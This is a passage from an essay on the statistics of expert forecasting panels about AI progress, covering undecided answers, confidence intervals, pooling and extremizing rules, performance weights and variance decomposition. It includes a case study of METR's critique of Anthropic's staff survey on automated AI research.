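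The ForecastBench result is less impressive on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where forecasters can see the current market price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given, though the Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. A panel asked about the ECI in 2029 would probably have no market price to copy.

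Adding many AI systems doesn't help. In the summer 2026 contest, the ten best systems together nearly matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points per question. The four best individual forecasters were still people.

Conditional questions, such as question 3 in the specimen, are harder for AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a test about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test. Conditional answers from people or machines are also easy to misread. A forecaster who expects higher scores if AI companies' revenue soars may be assuming that better models bring in revenue, so the answer doesn't show that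 more revenue would speed up progress.

AI systems can also contradict themselves when related questions are asked separately. Suppose a system assigns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to the three outcomes in one row of question 1. Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay $1.20 for three bets, exactly one of which pays $1, and so be certain to lose 20 cents. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest such guaranteed loss in AI forecasts about stock returns. The loss grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times as large. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) traces the problem to asking about each event separately. Organisers should therefore give an AI system all four questions at once, leave out unnecessary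 background and check that the answers are consistent.

AI forecasters don't fix the panel's most serious known weakness either. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Different AI forecasters may also rely on the same few underlying models, some made by the companies whose progress is in question, so their agreement is weak evidence.

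The best way to use AI systems is to have two or three with good forecasting records answer the questionnaire, and to report their forecasts separately from the experts'. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) similarly presents expert, public and AI forecasts side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons. The panel could read the AI systems' reasons between rounds, after giving its own first answers.

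## How should undecided and missing answers be counted?

Many polls of experts offer an "uncertain" option, and a large share of the panel often chooses it. Even a questionnaire that asks only for probabilities, like the specimen above, will get some blank answers. Whoever reports the result has to decide which of these people to include in the denominator, and that choice can change the figures more than a few experts changing their answers would.

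Suppose organisers ask 40 experts whether the speed-up in AI progress is a lasting trend or short-run variation. Of these, 14 say lasting, 9 say short-run, 13 tick "uncertain" and 4 never reply.

| Answer | Share of all 40 | Share of the 36 who replied | Share of the 23 who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 35% | 39% | 61% |
| Short-run | 22.5% | 25% | 39% |
| Undecided | 32.5% | 36% | – |
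| No answer | 10% | – | – |

All three figures for "lasting" are correct, but someone who reads only that 61 percent of experts expect the speed-up to last cannot tell that 17 of the 40 were left out of the calculation. Organisers should therefore always publish the four counts, from which anyone can work out the other figures.

### What an "uncertain" answer can mean

The 13 people who ticked "uncertain" may have had different reasons. Someone who has closely followed the argument over METR's November report may think the evidence is about evenly balanced. Someone who works on robot hands and hasn't looked at a benchmark since 2024 may have no informed view. A panelist who expects a one-off jump may find the question unclear because neither option fits. An employee of an AI company may have a firm opinion but be unwilling to give it because it rests on confidential results.

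Only the first of these people gave an answer about AI progress, equivalent to a probability near 50%. The robotics researcher's tick is evidence about the panel, the confused panelist's is evidence about the question, and the company employee's is effectively a missing answer.

A short follow-up can separate them. It might ask for the probability that the best ECI score will be at least 219 on 1 January 2029, which is the specimen's threshold for fast growth. It should then ask how low and how high that probability could end up if the panelist spent a day reading the published evidence. Without this second part, 50% is ambiguous, because a person with no idea may write 50% too. Anyone who would rather not give a number can say why. The 13 answers might look like this:

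| Follow-up answer | People | What "uncertain" meant |
|---|---|---|
| About 50%, and a day's reading would barely change it | 4 | Balanced evidence |
| 50%, but it could end up anywhere from 10% to 90% | 4 | Too little knowledge |
| 65% or 70% | 2 | Leaning towards lasting |
| 30% | 1 | Leaning towards short-run |
| No number, because a one-off jump fits neither option | 1 | Unclear question |
| No number, because of an employer's confidentiality rules | 1 | Unwillingness to answer |

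Three of the 13 did have a view, but they wanted to be surer than 65% or 70% before choosing a side. Someone else on the panel may have answered "lasting" at 55%. Whether people answer "uncertain" therefore depends partly on how sure they want to be before committing, so it is better to ask the whole panel for a probability, not just the undecided. The organisers can then pool the stated probabilities, but they shouldn't fill in 50% for people who gave none.

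### Confidence intervals assume a random sample

A share based on 23 people is imprecise, and reports often show this with a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, suits small groups:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 23, the Wilson formula gives 41% to 78%, and the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 41% to 81%. But if all 23 had said "lasting", the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 86% to 100%.

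Since 41% to 78% includes 50%, the invented panel doesn't show that most experts with a view expect the speed-up to last. Even this conclusion depends on treating the 23 people as a random draw from a large population of experts who would choose a side, but panels are rarely recruited that way. Organisers invite people they know or people others recommend, and those people decide whether to reply. On LEAP, employees of the leading AI companies were less likely to reply than other invited experts. If such employees are more likely to expect a lasting trend, a panel ten times as large, recruited in the same way, would produce a much narrower interval around a share that is still too low.

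If the organisers just want to know what these 40 people think, there is no sampling error, and the only uncertainty in the figure of 14 out of 40 comes from the people who did not say.

### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds show how much the unknown answers could matter, without assuming anything about why they are unknown. The share answering "lasting" is 14 out of 40 (35 percent) if the four people who never replied would all have said "short-run", and 18 out of 40 (45 percent) if they would all have said "lasting". If the 13 undecided people could also choose either answer, the upper bound rises to 31 out of 40 (78 percent).

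The distance between the bounds always equals the share of people whose answers could change, which is 10 percentage points in the narrow case and 42.5 in the wide one. The wide bounds and the Wilson interval both end at 78% by coincidence. The Wilson interval reflects random sampling variation among people who choose a side, while the bounds cover only the possible results for these 40 people.

Bounds also show how secure the lead of "lasting" over "short-run" is. It is now 14 to 9. The four missing people could at most cut it to 14 to 13, but the undecided could reverse it. "Short-run" would win if all 17 undecided and missing people had to choose and fewer than six chose "lasting".

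The bounds are too wide, though, because they treat every undecided person as having a hidden preference. In the follow-up, eight of the 13 had no preference, because they thought the evidence was balanced or knew too little. Only six people may have an undisclosed view: the four who never replied, the one who found the question unclear and the one with confidential information. If the three leaners are counted on the sides they lean towards, "lasting" has 16 of the 40 votes (40%) and could have at most 22 (55%). This range is about a third as wide as before, but it still doesn't settle whether a majority of the panel expects the speed-up to last.

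The same calculation works on real polls, such as the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Nearly half thought that AI could already improve itself or would be able to within two years, and about 15 gave another answer or none. Depending on what those 15 think, the true share among the 103 is between 48 and 62 percent.

When the response rate is very low, the bounds are too wide to be useful. About 10 percent of the researchers invited to the 2024 ESPAI round replied, so an opinion held by half of the respondents could be held by anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of those invited. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the nonrespondents, which the organisers should state.

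### How the Clark Center counts economists

The Kent Clark Center regularly polls more than 80 US economists, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. It separately counts panelists who are "uncertain", those who have "no opinion" and those who don't answer, groups that other polls often merge. NABE, a US association of business economists, combined "don't know" and "no opinion" into one category when it asked members whether current policy was too stimulative. Only 3 percent were in that category, so merging the two hid little, but it would hide much more in a poll where a third of the panel was undecided.

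The Clark Center's *Methodology* describes two ways of counting. In the unweighted results, the denominator is the whole panel, including people with no opinion and people who did not answer. For the weighted results, panelists rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Each option's share is the total confidence of the people who chose it, divided by the total confidence of everyone who responded, so people who did not answer are not counted.

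Suppose that in the invented panel the average confidence is 7 among those who say "lasting", 6 among those who say "short-run" and 4 among the undecided. Weighting each answer by confidence gives totals of 14 × 7 = 98, 9 × 6 = 54 and 13 × 4 = 52, which add up to 204. "Lasting" gets 98/204, or 48 percent, a fourth figure for the same 14 people. The undecided share falls from 36 percent of those who replied to 25 percent of the weighted total.

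Confidence ratings can help interpret an "uncertain" answer. A panelist who chooses it with a confidence of 9 probably thinks the evidence is balanced, while one who chooses it with a confidence of 2 probably knows little about the subject. The case for weighting answers by confidence is mixed. Gordon and Dahl, economists quoted by pstblog (2016), analysed a set of the panel's questions from 2012 and found that economists were much more confident about their own specialities and about topics with a large academic literature, as one would hope. But middle-aged economists were also the most confident and the oldest the least, so weighting shifts influence from the oldest to the middle-aged. In the Great Barrier Reef study, self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy. Organisers who use weights should therefore publish the unweighted counts too.

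In 2025 the center asked its US and European panels whether adopting AI would substantially increase the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* gives the answers, weighted by confidence:

| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Agreement is below half on both panels when uncertain answers are counted, but would be 85 percent in the US and 88 percent in Europe if they were excluded. These weighted figures leave out everyone who did not answer, so calculating worst-case bounds requires the unweighted results.

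The panelists' comments show that the answer options correspond only loosely to probabilities. Olivier Blanchard agreed with the statement but noted that uncertainty was unusually large. He put the chance that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.5% or more at above one half. Another economist with the same estimate could reasonably have ticked "uncertain". Aaron Edlin of Berkeley listed ways AI could raise productivity and ways it could lower it, such as by leaving people less educated.

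The question also combined at least two others, how fast the technology will advance and how fast businesses will adopt it. Daron Acemoglu, who disagreed with the statement, argued that the necessary applications don't exist yet and that complex organisations will take time to adopt them. Someone confident of rapid technical progress but unsure about adoption had no better choice than "uncertain". Asking about each separately would have shown which one respondents were unsure about.

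### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In a small survey, one missing answer can make the summary wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools, had more than a 50% chance of becoming a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that none of the 16 believed this.

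In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. At first, only 11 of the 16 people had chosen "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question.

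| Stage | Chance below 50% | Some other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case bounds for the share who thought the model had at least an even chance are 0 and 6 percent. The difference is small, but there was less reason than usual to assume a no, because the fifth person's only recorded answer to the question pointed toward yes. A survey of 16 people also can't rule out much. Anthropic deliberately picked people from several kinds of job, but even if the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff, the Wilson interval would reach 19 percent if none of them gave the model at least an even chance, and 28 percent if one did.

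Anthropic followed up only with the five of 16 respondents whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may have had a harder threshold in mind, but nobody checked. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wondered whether the follow-up amounted to a reminder not to say yes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher whom thezvi quotes, saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. It would be fairer to ask all 16 the same neutral question in writing and to publish both the original and follow-up answers.

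METR considered the answer options a more serious problem than the sample size. The lowest option covered 0% to just under 50%, so the survey would have given the same result whether all the staff thought the chance was 1% or 40%. A company trying to show that a risk is very low mainly needs to distinguish between such answers. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted more neutral wording, because one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

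METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not.

METR expected Anthropic to respond to the criticism by making two corrections to its report, and wrote a second version of the review on that basis. The corrected report would state that one respondent had never answered directly, and would describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. Leaving out that word had made the result look slightly stronger, since someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think larger ones would be.

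Editing the report could not fix the coarse options or the small sample. Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 respondents for Claude Mythos Preview and published it in April, before METR's review came out. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it left the answers unchanged and told readers so.

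## How should widely spread probabilities be combined?

The specimen questionnaire's threshold for fast growth is a best ECI score of 219 by 1 January 2029. Suppose five of ten experts put the chance of reaching it at 90% and the other five put it at 20%. Pooling combines such answers into one probability by a stated rule. Common rules would give 55%, 60% or 69% here, though no expert on the panel believes any of these figures.

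Some of the rules use odds, which are 9 for a probability of 90% (0.9/0.1) and 0.25 for 20%. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). The last column of the table shows what happens if one expert moves from 20% to 90%.

| Rule | Formula | Five at 90%, five at 20% | Six at 90%, four at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 55% | 62% |
| Median | The middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 55% | 90% |
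| Geometric mean of odds | (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 60% | 68% |
| Extremized geometric mean | The pooled odds, squared | 69% | 82% |
| Performance weights | *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

### Mean, median and geometric mean

The arithmetic mean keeps related answers consistent. If each expert's probabilities for three outcomes add up to 100%, the means will too, but the medians may not. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the economists' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress add up to 98.3%. To avoid this problem, Murphy and colleagues reported means for LEAP's scenario questions, although they used medians for most others.

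The mean is also exactly right when one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The median protects the result from exaggeration. If a company employee says 99% instead of 90% to sway the panel, the median stays the same. But when a panel splits into two camps, the median depends almost entirely on which camp is larger. If five experts say 20% and five say 90%, any number between those two has half the panel on each side, and the median is 55% only because the convention is to take the midpoint. If one expert then switches camps, the median moves by 35 points and the mean by seven.

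The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose one expert puts the chance that fast growth will last at 90% and another puts it at 20%, and both agree that a new test result is three times as likely if fast growth will last. Each expert multiplies their odds by three, so 90% becomes 96% and 20% becomes 43%. The geometric mean of the new odds is 4.5, or 82%. Pooling first gives odds of 1.5, and multiplying by three again gives 4.5. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 70% and pooling first gives 79%.

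However, the geometric rule's result can depend on how the organisers divide up the outcomes. Suppose two experts both give fast growth a 50% chance. One gives slower growth 45% and the old line 5%, and the other reverses those two figures. If the organisers treat fast growth as a yes-or-no question, the geometric rule gives it 50%. If they instead take the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescale the results to add up to 100%, fast growth gets 62.5%, even though both experts said 50%. The arithmetic mean gives 50% either way, which makes it the safer choice for the specimen's three-column question.

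The geometric rule also gives extreme answers great influence. If nine experts say 50% and the tenth says 0.1%, the mean is 45% and the geometric rule gives 33%. If the tenth says 0.01% instead, the mean stays at 45%, but the geometric rule gives 28%. A single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate 0%. This sensitivity is useful if the tenth expert knows something the others don't, but harmful if they carelessly typed a small number.

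In tests on real forecasts, the mean tends to do slightly worse than the median or the geometric mean of odds. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, a larger improvement than switching from the mean to either of the other rules. That is a good reason to ask a panel again after new evidence such as METR's November report.

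### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1. In terms of the probability *p*, the result is

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why moving a combined forecast further from 50% can improve it. Random errors pull the mean towards the middle, because someone who should say 90% can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. This shouldn't affect the median, since errors in either direction are equally common. But forecasters are also cautious because they know they lack information that others have, and this pulls both the mean and the median towards 50%. If each person's caution shrinks the logarithm of their odds to a fraction *c* of what the full evidence would support,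 raising the odds to the power 1/*c* corrects for it.

They tested this on 80 two-option questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Nearly 2,000 people took part in the tournament. For each question, the researchers split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise, then found the power that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Pooling rule | Best power | Score before | Score after |
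|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert group needed a stronger push, as expected if its members knew they were missing more information. After the push, it scored better than the more expert group. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each power using the same questions they used to measure the improvement.

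In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also found that a rule with one adjustable number, which extremizes the geometric mean of odds, beat several common rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 people. On the Metaculus questions, though, extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the geometric mean very slightly worse, with a score of 0.131 instead of 0.130.

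#### How much do the experts' sources overlap?

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) both argue that the right power depends on how much of their information the experts share. For example, suppose a new training method has an unknown success rate, and every rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at first. Two experts each watch two trials, and every trial succeeds. By Bayes' rule, each expert should then give the next trial a 3/4 chance of success.

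If the experts watched different trials, they saw four successes in total and the correct answer is 5/6, or 83%. Their mean of 75% is too low because it gives too much weight to the initial uncertainty, which each expert has already allowed for. If they watched the same two trials, 75% is correct and extremizing would make it worse. Both experts report 75% in either case, so choosing the power requires knowing where they got their information.

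For the two-camp panel, the combined probability depends heavily on how much evidence the experts share. If all ten had entirely separate evidence and had started from even odds, Bayes' rule would raise the pooled odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which gives 98%. If they had all seen the same evidence and merely read it differently, a power of 1 would be more reasonable, which leaves 60%. Experts on AI progress have mostly seen the same ECI scores and read the same METR report, so the power should be close to 1. A second round in which panelists exchange reasons increases this overlap, so organisers who do want to extremize should use a smaller power for second-round answers than for first-round ones.

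The effect of making a pooled forecast more extreme also depends on the starting point. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the probability everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. If the ten AI experts had all started from 70%, their pooled 60% would mean that the evidence counted against lasting growth. Doubling its distance from 70%, measured in log odds, would lower the forecast to 49%, whereas doubling its distance from 50% would raise it to 69%.

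Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared information can justify moving a pooled forecast towards the starting point. Their method did better than existing ones at predicting loan defaults and defective used cars, but it combined forecasts from algorithms. With thousands of past loans, an analyst can estimate how much to adjust. No comparable record exists for two-year forecasts of AI progress, so any power chosen for them is mostly a guess.

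### Cooke's performance weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If these are well judged, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th.

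The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. To find it, the organisers calculate

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*q*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each gap and *q* is the share that should have. They compare the result with a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off get no weight at all.

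Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. Ideally, the four gaps would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values. The first expert's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, which gives a calibration score of 0.97. The second expert is overconfident. Each gap contains five true values, so half of them fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, and the calibration score is about 0.0001. The first expert has nearly all the influence unless the second's information score is thousands of times higher.

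Reputation does not affect an expert's weight under this method, and overconfidence lowers it sharply. In published applications, the method has usually done better than equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but that is an easy test. Its advantage is smaller and less consistent on questions held back for checking. Simpler weights can also help. In the tournament on international events, Baron and colleagues got better scores when they weighted people by self-rated expertise and excluded those with the lowest ratings. In the Great Barrier Reef study, however, self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy.

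Suitable test questions are hard to find for the AI question. Twenty questions about benchmark scores in mid-2027 would mostly test whether an expert expected fast growth to continue for another six months. With an average correlation of 0.6, they would be worth fewer than two independent questions. An expert who thinks growth will slow in 2028 could do just as well on them as one who thinks it never will, so the weights wouldn't favour either view. If the test happened to give the 90% camp 70% of the weight, the pool would be 69%.

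### How much of the spread is disagreement?

Ten experts who all say 55% have the same mean as the two-camp panel. To tell the two panels apart, we can split the variance of the outcome. Imagine picking one expert at random and then letting the event happen with the probability that expert gave. If *p̄* is the mean, the variance is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = the average of *p*(1 − *p*) + the variance of the experts' probabilities

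The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is within-expert uncertainty, how unsure each expert is individually. The variance of their probabilities is between-expert disagreement.

| Panel | Mean | Total | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90%, five at 20% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Ten at 55% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| One at 40%, one at 10% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.165 | 0.0225 |

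For the first panel, 0.125 is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.8, and 0.1225 is the square of 0.35, the distance from each camp to the mean. The total is the same as for the panel where everyone says 55%, but almost half of the first panel's total comes from disagreement.

The between part shows how much resolving the dispute could reduce the expected error. Suppose one camp has the right probability, and each camp is equally likely to be the right one. Someone who forecasts 55% can expect a squared error of 0.2475, while someone who found out which camp was right and adopted its probability could expect 0.125. The unanimous panel has no dispute to resolve, so only evidence that none of its ten experts has could reduce the error.

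Experts can disagree widely even when the between share is small. The estimates of 40% and 10% differ by a factor of four, yet disagreement accounts for only 12% of the total variance. Even for the two camps, whose estimates are 70 points apart, the share is just under 50%.

By that standard, the disagreement on LEAP is large. Murphy and colleagues put it at 51 percent of the variance on questions that asked for ranges in the first three waves. This percentage can change with the forecast period. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, uncertainty within experts accounted for 65 percent of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but 53 percent for 2030, with disagreement making up the rest. The standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points between those years, so both parts grew, but disagreement grew faster.

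A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or substantially help to solve one, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median of 60% doesn't show this division, which is much like the one on the invented panel.

#### Combining ranges

Question 2 of the specimen asks for percentiles, which organisers commonly combine in one of two ways. They can take the median of the experts' answers for each percentile, or they can fit a distribution to each expert's answers and average the distributions into a mixture. For work hours in 2030, LEAP's median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9 and 28 percent, while the mixture's were 7.3 and 34.6 percent.

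The mixture is wider because it includes disagreement between experts, while the medians roughly show a typical expert's own range. A mixture can also be too wide to be a good forecast, even when every expert is well calibrated. Karger and colleagues therefore use medians for their main forecasts and mixtures to study disagreement.

### Economists' forecasts of AI's effects

Karger and colleagues go further than LEAP by splitting the variance into four parts. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about economic growth, employment and inequality in 2030 and 2050. Respondents took about eight hours on average to complete the survey.

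In the study's slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and the superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%.

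The economists' forecasts could vary because individual economists were unsure what growth would be in a given scenario or which scenario would occur, or because they disagreed with each other about either. The table gives each source's share of the variance. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
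|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement makes up only about 16 percent of the variance for growth in 2030, compared with half on LEAP. One likely reason is that economists have decades of growth figures to base their forecasts on, while many of LEAP's questions are about things that barely existed five years ago. The share is much larger for participation in 2050, reaching 62 percent among the study's AI specialists.

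Karger and colleagues conclude from the tiny figure in the last row that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI itself.

Economists disagree widely about the pace of AI, though the last row barely shows it. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. The table measures this disagreement by its effect on economic growth, and the economists' growth forecasts depend little on the scenario. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, a narrower span than the typical economist's own range of 1% to 4% with no scenario specified.

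The method also hides some of the dispute about pace. The researchers asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and with no scenario specified, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts any resulting gap in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are coarse and that people may have interpreted them differently, but think this had a limited effect.

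Anyone measuring how much experts disagree about the speed-up should therefore split the variance in the experts' answers about AI scores, not in their forecasts of the effects of AI progress.

### When should experts' answers stay separate?

Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If experts disagree about how something works, a pooled answer depends on how many supporters of each theory the organisers invited. Adding two more people who say 90% to the ten-person panel would raise the mean from 55% to 61% without adding any evidence. Real panels can differ by at least that much. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10% in the Karger study but 20% when LEAP used the same scenarios in February 2026, though some of the difference may be due to the later date.

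Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also warns against combining judgments that rest on different views of the underlying causes. Analysts should instead work through the problem separately with each expert's answer and see whether the conclusion changes. Averaging can produce a belief that makes no sense under any theory. If one camp on the invented panel thinks AI is now speeding up its own development, and the other thinks companies have nearly used up a one-time gain, a forecast of 55% describes neither situation.

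The usual reply is that decision-makers still need a single probability. Suppose an organisation can spend money now on preparations that will save it $10 million if fast growth lasts and nothing otherwise. If the preparations cost $1 million, they are worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so both camps would recommend them and there is no need to pool. If they cost $3 million, the break-even probability is 30% and the camps give opposite advice. The organisation then has to weigh one camp against the other, even if it never writes the weights down. If it decides not to prepare, it is in effect giving the 90% camp less than one seventh of the weight, because any larger weight would bring the mean above 30%.

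This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't justify publishing one number as the panel's opinion. Organisations with different costs need different information from the same panel. At a cost of $3 million, preparing is worthwhile under every pooling rule in the first table that gives a figure. At $6.5 million, it is worthwhile under the extremized geometric mean but not under the mean, the median or the plain geometric mean, so the decision depends on a technical choice that few readers would notice.

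### Pooling within each explanation

A middle course is to pool the experts who share an explanation and then combine the explanations with stated weights. Organisers can sort panelists by their answers to question 4 of the specimen, which asks what caused the recent rise in scores. If the five who say 90% think AI's own contribution to research is the main cause, and the five who say 20% think it is a temporary shift in how companies use computing power, the result is

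*w* × 90% + (1 − *w*) × 20%

where *w* is the probability that AI's contribution is the main cause. With *w* at 25%, the forecast is 37.5%. At 50% it is 55%, and at 75% it is 72.5%. Readers who disagree with the organisers' weight can put in their own.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule for combining probabilities across groups, because only one cause can be the main one. Experts within a group accept the same explanation but may know different facts, so the geometric mean of their odds is easier to defend, perhaps with slight extremizing, though the groups will often be small. Some people will believe in a mixture of causes. METR, for example, attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The question should therefore set a threshold, such as whether AI accounts for more than half of the acceleration, so that exactly one answer is true.

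Sorting people by their preferred explanation still leaves a problem, because someone who says 90% has already allowed for the chance of being wrong about the cause. It is better to ask every panelist for three numbers: the probability that AI is the main cause, the probability of fast growth if it is, and the probability of fast growth if it isn't. If all ten agreed that fast growth has a 95% chance if AI is the main cause and a 10% chance otherwise, those who say 90% would have to be 94% sure that AI is the main cause, and those who say 20% only 12% sure. Their whole disagreement would then be about the cause, which evidence from inside the companies could settle long before 2029.

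The same three numbers show how much such evidence should change the forecast. Suppose a reader is undecided between the explanations, with *w* at 50%, and so gives fast growth a 52.5% chance. A company then publishes data that would be three times as likely if AI were the main cause as under the other explanation. The reader's *w* rises to 75%, and the chance of fast growth rises to about 74%.

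## How should a split result be reported?

Most people who hear about an expert panel read only a sentence or two about it, and even careful researchers can get those sentences wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had two disputes over such summaries of its LEAP surveys, one about a percentage and the other about a single word.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

Experts were asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios as the best match for the world. On average, they forecast that 23% would choose the scenario of rapid AI progress. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario, but the experts had only been asked to forecast shares of votes.

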